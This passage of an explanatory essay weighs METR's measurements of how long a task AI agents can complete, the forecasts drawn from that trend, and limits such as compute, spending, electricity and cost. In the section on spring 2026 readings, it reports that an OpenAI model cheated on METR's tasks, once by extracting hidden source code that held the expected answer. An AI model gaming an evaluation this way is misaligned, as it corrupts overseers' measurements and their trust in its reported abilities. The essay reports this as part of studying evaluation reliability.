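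AI can also cross a wide range of human skill quickly if it improves faster. At one doubling every 131 days, METR's rate for the length of software tasks since 2023, the 17.5 doublings of the chess range would take a little over six years instead of 49. Other skills may not improve at that rate, but if they do, people would still have several years between AI that matches a beginner and AI that beats everyone in a field as wide as chess. In a field as narrow as persuasion, they would have about four months.

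## The case that the trend will soon carry AI past people

The main evidence that AI will soon match people at long and difficult work is the record of time horizons kept by METR, a nonprofit with about 30 staff. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that AI researchers and Wall Street investors study METR's chart for signs that the boom is speeding up or tapering off, and compares the chart with the one behind Moore's law.

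People who rely on the chart argue that human working time puts very weak and very strong models on the same scale, and that AI capability on that scale has grown exponentially since 2019 with no sign of slowing. They accept that the measurements may be too high or too low, but argue that such an error would shift the predicted dates by a year or two without changing the direction of the trend. They conclude that, unless something new gets in the way, AI will soon manage tasks that take a skilled person a month and, not long after, tasks that take a year.

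Some people expect AI to overtake humans soon for other reasons, such as a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, or how quickly AI advanced in mathematics.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Models released years apart are hard to compare because a test that suits the earlier one is trivial for the later one, while the earlier one scores zero on a test that suits the later one. Many benchmarks also leave out tasks that current models can already do, which makes AI look worse next to people than it is. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, got around this by rating every task in the same unit, the time it takes a person.

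The study started with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The 66 shortest take a person between 1 and 30 seconds and were included so that models from before 2023 could pass some tasks. In one, the model has to identify which of four files is a shell script. Longer tasks include fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation (9 minutes), working out from examples how to convert data into another format and writing a script to do it (56 minutes), and achieving a 30-fold speedup in a program that tests trading strategies (8 hours). The longest take about 30 hours.

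Skilled people with an average of about five years of relevant experience then made more than 800 timed attempts at the tasks, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. METR had no human times for 21 of the tasks, so its researchers estimated them.

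These people were new to each project. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes new measurements, METR therefore advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

Each model gets about eight tries at every task, and each try either passes or fails. Where a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at the level that people reached. The time people need for a task is a good guide to how hard it is for AI. In Kwa and colleagues' data, it accounted for about 80 percent of the variation between tasks in how often models succeeded. Without this relationship, a length of time would not be a sensible measure of a model's ability.

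The next step is to fit a logistic curve to each model's results. If t is the time a task takes a person, the curve has the form

**chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)**

where h and β are the numbers that make the curve fit best. When t equals h, the chance is one half whatever β is, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. β describes how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. Take a model with a horizon of one hour and a β of 1. It has an 80 percent chance on a 15-minute task and a 20 percent chance on a 4-hour one. A larger β would bring the first figure closer to 100 percent and the second closer to zero.

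Finally, METR plots each leading model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against the model's release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always passed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In METR's sense, a long task is a single piece of work that nobody can easily split, such as debugging a complex system where each fix exposes a new problem. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not add up to a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once.

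### What METR found

GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had a 50 percent horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes, a 3,300-fold increase, or nearly 12 doublings in about six years. Kwa and colleagues fitted a line with a doubling time of 207 days (95 percent confidence interval 166 to 240). METR's later figure for 2019 to 2025, which includes more models, is 196 days.

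Kwa and colleagues also read a sample of failed runs. In 12 of 31 failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1, a later model that reasons at length before it answers, did so in only 2 of 32. The comparison is rough because o1's failures came on harder tasks, but it suggests that horizons have grown partly because models have learned to recover from their mistakes.

In January 2026 METR released version 1.1 of the measurement, which has 228 tasks instead of 170, and retested 14 of its 33 models. The table gives the doubling times under both versions, with 95 percent confidence intervals where METR reports them.

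| Models included | Original tasks | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

For models from before 2023, version 1.1 reuses the old measurements, which is partly why the first row doesn't change.

Both columns show faster growth in recent years, so the new tasks don't fully explain the speed-up, but they do affect how large it looks. They lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, which made the line between them steeper. METR had no strict rule for choosing tasks, and it thinks the new set probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty.

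Version 1.1 has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR has measured human times for only 5 of them, and the other 26 times are estimates. This is probably the weakest part of the measurement, because the horizons of the strongest models depend heavily on the longest tasks. If the estimates were twice as long as they should be, recent horizons would be too high while early ones stayed the same, and AI would seem to be improving faster than it is.

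### Readings since the spring of 2026

In May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that its tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

The next model's horizon was even harder to estimate. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) gives three estimates of the horizon, depending on how the cheating runs are treated. If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, the horizon is 11.3 hours. If it counts as success, the horizon is more than 270 hours. Excluding those runs gives 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The lowest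 and highest estimates are about 4.6 doublings apart, which is equivalent to 20 months of progress at 131 days per doubling.

METR published new results in November, after adding tasks that take people far longer than those in the old set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks leading models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. This doubling time, about 110 days, falls between METR's two recent estimates from January.

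This is about what someone who trusted the trend in the spring would have expected. If the horizon was 16 hours in April, reaching a 40-hour work week would take another 1.3 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, that would happen in late September, the month OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Both measurements are rough, and one success over five months is a weak test. But growth had not stalled at the point where the old tasks ran out, which a sceptic might have suspected while METR had no way to check.

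### Why extrapolators trust the line more than the points

The doubling time can be estimated fairly precisely even though the confidence interval for a single model's horizon is often very wide. Kwa and colleagues explain that the errors are correlated across models. Tasks that take people the same time vary a lot in how hard they are for AI. If METR happened to choose tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon would be too long by roughly the same factor. On a logarithmic scale, that shifts the whole trend line up without changing its slope.

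METR uses the same reasoning when it says that a tenfold error in its measured horizons would shift the dates by only about two years. Kwa and colleagues conclude that even with errors that large, within a decade AI agents will independently do a large fraction of the software tasks that now take people days or weeks.

A small check on METR's own software shows that errors of this size are realistic. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in the code as the people who maintained it. AI performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. So an AI system with a ten-hour horizon based on contractors' times might have a horizon of about an hour based on maintainers' times. At the extrapolators' rate of one doubling every 131 days, closing that gap would take 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 10 to 18 months.

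The argument works only if the error is the same for old and new models. Suppose GPT-2's two seconds were right but o3's 110 minutes should have been 11. The total growth would then be 8.4 doublings instead of 11.7, and the doubling time would be about 40 percent longer. This kind of error matters far more than one that affects all models equally, because it changes the growth rate. It could come from bad time estimates for the longest tasks, or from AI companies training their models on work that resembles METR's tests more closely each year.

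Kwa and colleagues tested in two ways whether the trend holds on more realistic work. First, they rated METR's longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both, and progress on the messier half showed no sign of levelling off. Second, they repeated the analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real repair jobs from open-source software. Growth was again exponential, with a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suspect that the time estimates for the easier repair jobs are too short, which would make early models look weaker and growth look faster than it was.

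These checks are good evidence that growth was exponential on several kinds of software task, but much weaker evidence about its rate, because two sets of tasks gave rates that differed by a factor of two.

METR also compared curves and found that, for models released between early 2019 and March 2025, an exponential fits the horizons much better than a straight line, and better than a hyperbola, which grows faster than exponentially and reaches infinity at a finite date. METR didn't adopt a logistic curve, which levels off at a ceiling, because it has seen no slowdown, and without one, small changes in the data greatly change the estimated ceiling. People who extrapolate the trend take this as a reason to keep the simplest curve until the data contradict it. That is a reasonable default, but these data could not reveal a ceiling a few doublings ahead.

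### Beyond software

The trend matters more if it extends beyond software, and METR's 2025 study of other domains found similar exponential growth in most of them, though at very different levels. Self-driving was a slow exception, with one doubling every 20 months.

The similar growth rates matter most to people extrapolating the trend, because a field that lags behind software but improves as fast will reach any given level a fixed time after software does. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A field whose horizon is a thousand times shorter than software's would reach software's present level in 3.6 years if its horizon doubled every 131 days, but would take almost 17 years at the pace of self-driving.

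The domain study therefore supports the claim that exponential growth is common, but it undermines any single date for AI overtaking people "in general". Someone who extrapolates from software to all work has to assume that progress in the slow fields will speed up, either on its own or with the help of very capable software agents.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes the uneven progress partly to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success and has produced much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics. This training works best where a computer can check the answer, and is much harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to become clear, as when a scientist chooses a new research direction. In METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff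 considered none of the evaluations useful.

### From a week's work to a year's

The usual targets for extrapolation are a month of work (167 hours, as Kwa and colleagues count it) and a year (about 2,000 hours). Going from 16 hours to 2,000 takes just under seven doublings. The table applies METR's three rates to two starting points, 16 hours in April 2026 and 40 hours in September.

| Starting point | Doubling time | One-month tasks | One-year tasks |
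|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, April 2026 | 89 days | February 2027 | December 2027 |
| | 131 days | June 2027 | October 2028 |
| | 196 days | January 2028 | January 2030 |
| 40 hours, September 2026 | 89 days | March 2027 | January 2028 |
| | 131 days | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| | 196 days | October 2027 | September 2029 |

At the rate that Faisal reports for November, 3.6 months, one-year tasks would arrive in the late spring of 2028.

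Changing the growth rate moves the date for one-year tasks by about two years, while changing the starting point moves the dates by four months at most. In METR's first published extrapolation, from 2025, Kwa and colleagues projected that the horizon would exceed one month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Every date in the table for one-month tasks is before mid-2028, even at the slowest rate, because horizons grew faster after 2024 than the long-run trend implied.

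These dates all assume a 50 percent success rate, which is too low for most uses. Kwa and colleagues found that 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled just as fast, every 204 days. By the extrapolators' logic, requiring higher reliability therefore delays each date by a fixed amount. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critical essay from November 2026, puts the 80 percent horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 4 hours. One-year tasks are nine doublings beyond that. At 131 days per doubling, AI would reach them in the summer of 2029, about nine months later than at 50 percent.

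Very high reliability would take longer. If the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent one, METR's curve puts the 99 percent horizon at one ninety-ninth of the 50 percent one. A model with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours would then reach 99 percent only on tasks of about ten minutes. The horizon would have to double 6.6 times, which would take 2.4 years at 131 days per doubling, before a model could do 16-hour tasks that reliably. This estimate extends the curve well beyond the data. METR doesn't report 99 percent horizons because it would need many more very short tasks and because one broken task could distort the result, but it expects them to follow a similar trend.

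### What the extrapolators conclude

Kwa and colleagues extrapolate that, if their results carry over to real software work, AI will within five years be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. They call this extrapolation naive and say it could be wrong if their tasks are too unlike real work or if the trend changes. METR also rejects the idea that a long time horizon means AI can automate jobs, since most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score.

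Benjamin Todd, the founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated horizons for models that METR's old tasks could not measure. His method uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI fits to each model's results on many benchmarks. Among the models that METR had measured, the 80 percent horizon doubled with each gain of about five ECI points, so a model's score on such an index gives a rough horizon even if METR has not produced one. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Todd used Anthropic's internal index to estimate that the best available models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This is close to the work week that Faisal reports, which gives the method some support, although the method assumes that a relationship observed on shorter tasks also holds on longer ones.

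Forecasters who follow these numbers closely have also found their own predictions too cautious. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. The following month, Cotra wrote in *i underestimated ai capabilities again* that the software engineering predictions already seemed much too conservative.

### The argument from AI doing AI research

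By November 2026 the most alarming forecasts had shifted from extending METR's line to predicting that it will bend upward, because AI systems now help build their successors. Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI sooner, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. People in the field call a runaway version of this loop an intelligence explosion.

The main new evidence here also comes from METR, four of whose researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and reported on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they estimate that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at close to twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, with a lot of uncertainty, and is confident that faster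 growth in computing power did not cause it. It also found no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that finding.

METR estimates that progress on Anthropic's own index sped up by a factor of 1.9. If the growth of horizons sped up by the same factor, the doubling time would fall from 131 days to 69, and the seven doublings from 16 hours to a work year would take 16 months instead of 30. This calculation assumes that the pace rises only once, but if the feedback argument is right, the pace will keep rising.

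There are good reasons for doubt. METR noted that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. It also noted that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and does little of the research by itself. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, because it might help competitors, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

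Several well-known forecasters nevertheless moved their predictions to earlier dates in the weeks around the report. Mother Jones quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, as now expecting the intelligence explosion in 2027 "after all". Cotra said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking in a personal capacity, saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of someone or something overthrowing the government.

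Of these statements, only Kokotajlo's gives an expected date. Cotra describes what a simple reading of the evidence would imply, and her word "naively" suggests she doesn't fully endorse that reading. Christiano describes a risk, which can be worth acting on even if it is unlikely. Mother Jones adds that such short timelines are outliers even among people who worry about AI takeover, most of whom think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away.

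*Quickly, There's No Time*, a November 2026 review of these updates, takes a middle position, putting the chance that AI able to fully automate AI research arrives in 2027 not far below 50 percent. It says it would be surprising, though not shocking, if nothing close to such AI existed by the end of 2028. It also criticises people for reacting so strongly to one report when Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their faster pace for months. Because small differences in how fast an exponential accelerates can produce very different dates, the review advises against plans that depend on the crucial events either happening or not happening in 2027.

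### Mathematics, and the forecasts of DeepMind's founders

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. That changed in November, largely because of developments in mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

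Patel expects other fields to follow mathematics, where AI went quickly from solving set problems to proving results that no expert had been able to prove. But a proof is about the easiest kind of expert work to check, which makes mathematics unusually well suited to reinforcement learning. The analogy is stronger for AI research that consists of running experiments with measurable results than for fields where experts disagree about what counts as good work.

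Two founders of DeepMind, now part of Google, have predicted when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. Demis Hassabis expects it within two to three years, the Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 in *'It's Soon'*. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has proposed an unusually demanding test, which is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity. Shane Legg uses the term "minimal AGI" for a less demanding standard. In November he put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at more than 50 percent, with a provisional estimate of 65 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

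Time horizons can't confirm or refute these forecasts, because nobody has established what horizon, if any, amounts to general intelligence, but they can show how much progress would happen by the forecast dates if the trend held. If the horizon started at 16 hours in April 2026 and doubled every 131 days, it would reach about 460 hours, or nearly three months of work, by the end of 2027. Doubling every 89 days would bring it to more than a year of work by then, and doubling every 196 days to a little under a month. On the 131-day trend, the horizon would be one work year when Hassabis's window opens in October 2028 and nearly seven work years when it closes a year later. Einstein took about eight years to derive general relativity after his first idea in 1907, so a project of that length would still be slightly beyond the horizon when the window closes, even at a 50 percent success rate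 and even if physics were as easy for AI as software.

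## The case that the trend will bend before the gap is closed

Every date in METR's extrapolation depends on the horizon continuing to double. The trend line shows past doublings but not their cause, so people who expect it to bend look at what drove the growth. They argue that AI improved exponentially because companies put exponentially growing amounts of computing power, money and research effort into it. Each further step takes several times the resources of the one before. No company, power grid or economy can keep multiplying its inputs indefinitely, and when their growth slows, progress will slow too, whether or not AI has reached human level by then.

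This argument can hold even if the data show no slowdown, because growth that depends on a finite budget looks like any other growth until the budget runs short.

### Diminishing returns

A scaling law is a measured relationship between the compute (the amount of calculation) that goes into training a model and how well the model performs. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, write it as

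**Y = C^α**

where C is compute, Y is performance and the exponent α depends on the task, the model and the data. Performance here is usually the inverse of some measure of error, so doubling it means halving the error. For a wide selection of models, α lies between 0.05 and 0.15. Doubling performance takes about 100 times the compute if α is 0.15, about 1,000 times if it is 0.1, and about a million times if it is 0.05.

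Companies have increased the compute in the largest training runs about fourfold a year for a decade, according to the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026). At that rate compute grows a thousandfold in five years, so with an α of 0.1 performance doubles every five years. Suppose instead that compute quadruples in the first year and then grows by that same amount each year. After five years it is 16 times its original size instead of 1,024 times, and performance has improved by 32 percent instead of doubling.

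Time horizons have doubled much faster than once every five years, partly because a small drop in the error rate can make much longer tasks possible and partly because companies have improved their models in other ways besides making training runs larger. But Douglas and Verstyuk also found diminishing returns across AI research as a whole, with outputs growing exponentially but more slowly than the computing power behind them. The stock of computing power in the United States doubled about every two years, while the yearly numbers of AI papers and patents doubled only about every ten years. Their index of performance on thousands of benchmarks doubled every two and a half to three years.

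To explain the difference, they use a standard formula from economics:

**output = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8**

K is computing power, L is the number of researchers and A is their productivity. With the same researchers, doubling computing power raises output by 15 percent, so doubling output takes five doublings of computing power, a 32-fold increase. This matches the five-to-one ratio between ten years and two. The exponents come from payroll data, which show that about 80 percent of the value added by research organisations goes to staff. Because Douglas and Verstyuk didn't choose the exponents to fit the AI data, the rough match over five decades is better evidence than an ordinary curve fit.

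The formula fits papers and patents better than benchmarks, which improved three to four times as fast. One likely reason is that AI took a growing share of all computing. The revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was equivalent to 3 percent of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18 percent in 2022. If AI's share was 18 percent in 2022, it could double only about two and a half more times before reaching 100 percent. After that, AI's computing power could grow only as fast as computing as a whole, unless people spent far more on computers, which they have since done.

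### How long spending can keep doubling

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that US spending on AI compute was $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. They used electricity consumption to estimate how many hours AI chips had run, then priced those hours at rental rates. Spending grew by more than 140 percent a year, doubling about every nine months.

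Figures for company investment cover different sets of companies and include some non-AI equipment, but they all indicate that spending is rising. The International Energy Agency, in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, puts the capital spending of five large technology companies at more than $400 billion in 2025 and expects it to rise another 75 percent in 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, gives a 2026 total of up to $828 billion for five companies. Mint's *AI revenues are growing fast, but not fast enough* has the widest count, with $450 billion in 2025, $900 billion in 2026 and an expected $1.4 trillion in 2027. On that count, spending doubles in 2026 and then grows by 56 percent in 2027.

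World output is about $120 trillion a year, so $900 billion is already about 0.75 percent of it. The table shows how long spending would take to reach larger shares, ignoring growth in world output.

| Share of world output | Yearly spending | Doublings from $900 billion | If spending doubles every year | If it grows 56% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $2.4 trillion | 1.4 | 1.4 years | 2.2 years |
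| 5% | $6 trillion | 2.7 | 2.7 years | 4.3 years |
| 10% | $12 trillion | 3.7 | 3.7 years | 5.9 years |
| 25% | $30 trillion | 5.1 | 5.1 years | 7.9 years |

The amount in the last row is roughly what the world now invests in everything, including houses, roads and factories. Spending that doubled every year would reach that amount by about 2031. Growth this fast would exhaust even a huge budget in a few years, which is also how long exponential growth can take to close a huge gap.

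Whether the money runs out before AI catches up depends on the size of the gap. If the length of the software tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every 131 days, as in METR's trend, AI will reach one-year tasks in the autumn of 2028. If spending doubled every year until then, it would reach $3.6 trillion, or 3 percent of world output. That is enormous but possible, and somewhat more than the world spends on its armed forces. In a field where AI's time horizon is a thousand times shorter than in software, AI would reach one-year tasks in 2032 at the same pace, and spending that doubled every year would by then be almost half of world output. The budget argument is therefore weak against forecasts for software over the next two years, but very strong against forecasts that need many more doublings.

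Investors could also lose patience much earlier. By Mint's count, the companies borrowed more than $400 billion in 2026 to pay for the expansion, and by late July the shares of the biggest AI firms had fallen 15 percent from their June peak. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, found no retreat in spending so far. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Their combined spending plans for the full year fell slightly because Microsoft cut $5 billion from its own after outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

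AI may pay for its own growth, but only if the revenue arrives before lenders stop lending. If AI systems can do a large part of the work that people now earn wages for, companies could sensibly spend several percent of world output on them, and the output itself would grow. That revenue depends on AI doing real jobs, which is harder than passing benchmarks.

### What happens if the money stops growing

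Progress would continue even if spending stayed flat, because spending is only one of three things that have been growing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute a dollar buys grows 1.5-fold a year, investment in hardware 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Algorithmic efficiency improves when researchers find ways to get the same result with less compute. Together, the three multiply "effective compute" by about 11 each year, a figure Genewein and colleagues round down to 10.

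The next table assumes that the horizon doubles each time effective compute grows by a fixed factor, chosen so that the present mix gives METR's doubling time of 131 days. The results are rough because the growth factors are averages over about a decade, while the 131 days describe models since 2023.

| What keeps growing | Effective compute per year | Horizon doubles every | From 16 hours to a work year |
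|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware, spending and algorithms | 11.3-fold | 131 days | 2.5 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | 4.5-fold | 211 days | 4.0 years |
| Hardware only | 1.5-fold | 782 days | 14.9 years |

If only spending levels off, AI reaches one-year tasks about 18 months later than on the trend. A long delay requires algorithmic progress to stall too. Genewein and colleagues report that this progress has been steady for a decade and has come mostly from many small improvements, which makes a sudden stop less likely than if it had depended on a few big discoveries. But researchers find improvements by running experiments, which tend to get larger as models do. Flat budgets would therefore probably slow algorithmic progress as well, and the delay would fall between those in the second and third rows.

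### Electricity and equipment

Power may limit growth before money does. The IEA's World Energy Outlook, published in November 2026, projects that data centres' electricity use will double to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). AI facilities are expected to account for about three quarters of the increase. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, companies have planned far more capacity than the grids can now support at peak, and the IEA expects that some of it will never be built. It also expects shortages of advanced chip packaging, memory chips and power equipment to last for years, and has lowered its projection because of them.

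AI's use of power has grown much faster than this. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that power use grew 50 percent in 2025 at AI-focused data centres, compared with 17 percent at all data centres. The combined capacity of 93 large AI sites that the agency tracks rose about tenfold in two years, to 17 gigawatts in September 2026. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports that the world's data centres have a total capacity of 120 gigawatts and should add another 120 by the end of the decade, three quarters of it for AI.

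These figures imply a sharp slowdown. Adding 90 gigawatts to the 17 at the tracked sites gives 107, which AI capacity would reach in the spring of 2028 if it kept growing tenfold every two years. In the IEA's outlook, it reaches that level only at the end of the decade. Capacity would double 2.7 times in a little over four years, after doubling 3.3 times in the past two. Some AI capacity is at other sites, so the real starting point is higher and the remaining proportional growth even smaller.

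Companies can avoid some of the delay by generating their own electricity. Tom's Hardware notes that some are installing jet engines on their sites to do this, though turbine blades are now scarce too. Building a renewable power plant takes one to five years and transmission work can take three to five times as long, so even companies with unlimited money can't end a 2026 shortage of grid capacity by 2028. This is compatible with METR's finding of no major obstacle at Anthropic over the next 12 months, because much of the equipment for that period is already in place or under construction.

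Better chips and algorithms also get more out of each unit of electricity. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that US AI compute, measured in physical calculations, more than tripled in each of 2024 and 2025, growing faster than spending because newer chips did more per dollar. A power limit therefore limits how many chips can run at once, but AI can keep improving under it, at roughly the pace in the second row of the table above.

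### The cost of a longer task

METR's horizons measure what a model can do regardless of cost. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that over seven years models grew about 4,000-fold in size and the amount of text they generate per task grew about 100,000-fold. If part of the growth in horizons came from spending more on each task, AI could become able to complete tasks of a given length well before it was economical to use it for them.

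Ord compares models by hourly rate, which is the cost of running a model on a task at the limit of its 50 percent horizon divided by the time the task takes a person. If a model costs $20 to run on a task that takes a person two hours, its rate is $10 an hour, however quickly the model finishes. Ord read these rates off a METR chart of performance against cost, where a human software engineer costs $120 an hour.

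| Model | Length of task | Cost per human hour |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | its most economical length | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | where its performance levels off | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45 minutes | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours | $120 |
| o3 | 1.5 hours, its full horizon | $350 |

At GPT-5's two hourly rates, a 45-minute task costs about $10 and a two-hour task costs $240, which is about 25 times as much for a task 2.7 times as long. A person's wages for the two-hour task would also be $240, but GPT-5 fails at tasks of that length about half the time. Across models, longer horizons also came with higher hourly rates. Ord concludes that practical use of AI agents will fall further and further behind METR's trend.

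Ord calls the evidence moderate, which seems fair. The chart covers few models, the correlation between them is weak, and METR's estimated prices for the OpenAI models were probably several times too high. More recent evidence suggests otherwise. In the theoretical physics test described earlier, GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $2.33 per problem, or about 30 cents an hour for a problem that takes an expert eight hours. Calculations with a definite answer may be unusually cheap for AI, but the result shows that high ability doesn't always come at a high hourly cost.

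Prices for any fixed level of ability also fall quickly. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates of five- to tenfold a year and 13-fold a year. Korinek and McKelvey found that the price per word fragment fell about 35-fold a year for a given level of performance, but because models also wrote longer answers, the effective price fell about 16-fold. Part of the decline may come from price competition, and Genewein and colleagues more cautiously estimate that the underlying computing cost falls fourfold a year. Even at that rate, o3's $350 an hour would fall to the human rate of $120 in about nine months.

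A nine-month delay between the first demonstration of an ability and its affordable use matters little, but under Ord's argument the delay would grow. If the hourly rate at the longest achievable task length triples every year while the price of any fixed ability falls tenfold a year, each year of progress adds almost six months to the delay. The argument depends on whether hourly rates at the frontier are rising this way, and Ord did not plot them against release dates.

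A post in *the scaling sequence discussion thread with toby ord* raises a different objection. Comparing hourly rates assumes that a task twice as long is worth exactly twice as much, because a person's hourly wage stays the same. The post calls this assumption implausible and suggests that the value of stronger models may be growing exponentially along with their cost. A company might pay a great deal for a difficult project that its staff can't do at all, even if AI costs more per hour than they do.

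### Earlier exponentials in technology

The clock speed of computer chips stopped growing exponentially, while another exponential trend in the same chips continued. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, ran at 0.74 megahertz, or 740,000 cycles a second. In late 2004 a Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz, about 5,000 times as fast, which is a doubling every 2.7 years. Intel cancelled a planned 4-gigahertz version that year. Twenty years later the fastest desktop processors reached 6.2 gigahertz in short bursts, whereas the old trend would have taken them to about 670 gigahertz.

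Processor clock speeds stopped rising quickly in the mid-2000s because of heat. As transistors shrank, engineers had been able to lower the voltage, so faster chips didn't get much hotter. Once they could lower it very little further, a much faster clock would have overheated the chip.

Transistor counts kept rising. The 1971 chip had 2,300 transistors and the 2004 Pentium 4 had 125 million. Each of the two pieces of silicon in Nvidia's B200, an AI chip from 2024, has 104 billion. The count therefore doubled roughly every two years from 2004 to 2024, although the Nvidia chip is also several times larger in area. Engineers used the extra transistors to do many calculations at once instead of doing each one faster. This change was awkward for ordinary software but suited AI, because training a model consists mostly of calculations that can run at the same time.

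In 2003, someone extrapolating both trends from past data alone could have been equally confident in each, and would have been badly wrong about one of them within two years. An engineer who knew about voltage and heat would have had a much better chance of predicting which trend would last.

Exponential growth can also end because nobody will pay for the next doubling. The official speed record for aircraft rose from 41 kilometres an hour in 1906 to 3,530 in 1976, more than six doublings in seventy years. It has not risen in the fifty years since, although rocket planes had already flown about twice as fast in the 1960s. Few customers needed more speed, and it was enormously expensive.

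Time horizons, like transistor counts and unlike clock speed, don't depend on a single component. When one method of improving AI becomes too expensive, researchers can switch to another. Genewein and colleagues describe such a switch in training. Models used to get most of their ability from pretraining, in which they learn to predict huge amounts of human text. Over the past year, later stages that rely heavily on reinforcement learning have begun to overtake pretraining as the largest use of compute. Models also improve by "thinking" for longer before they answer.

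Newer methods may stop producing gains sooner than pretraining did. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* summarises two other essays by Ord, which argue that reinforcement learning gives much poorer returns on extra compute than pretraining does, and that most recent gains in reasoning came from using more compute for each answer. Gains from a method that starts with a tiny budget can grow very fast for a few years because the budget is catching up, but that growth ends once the method takes up most of the money.

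### Limits close to human level

If money and electricity were the only causes of a slowdown, it would be a coincidence for AI to slow down just below human level. Two further arguments explain why it might slow down near that level, and both rest on the fact that today's models learn mostly from people.

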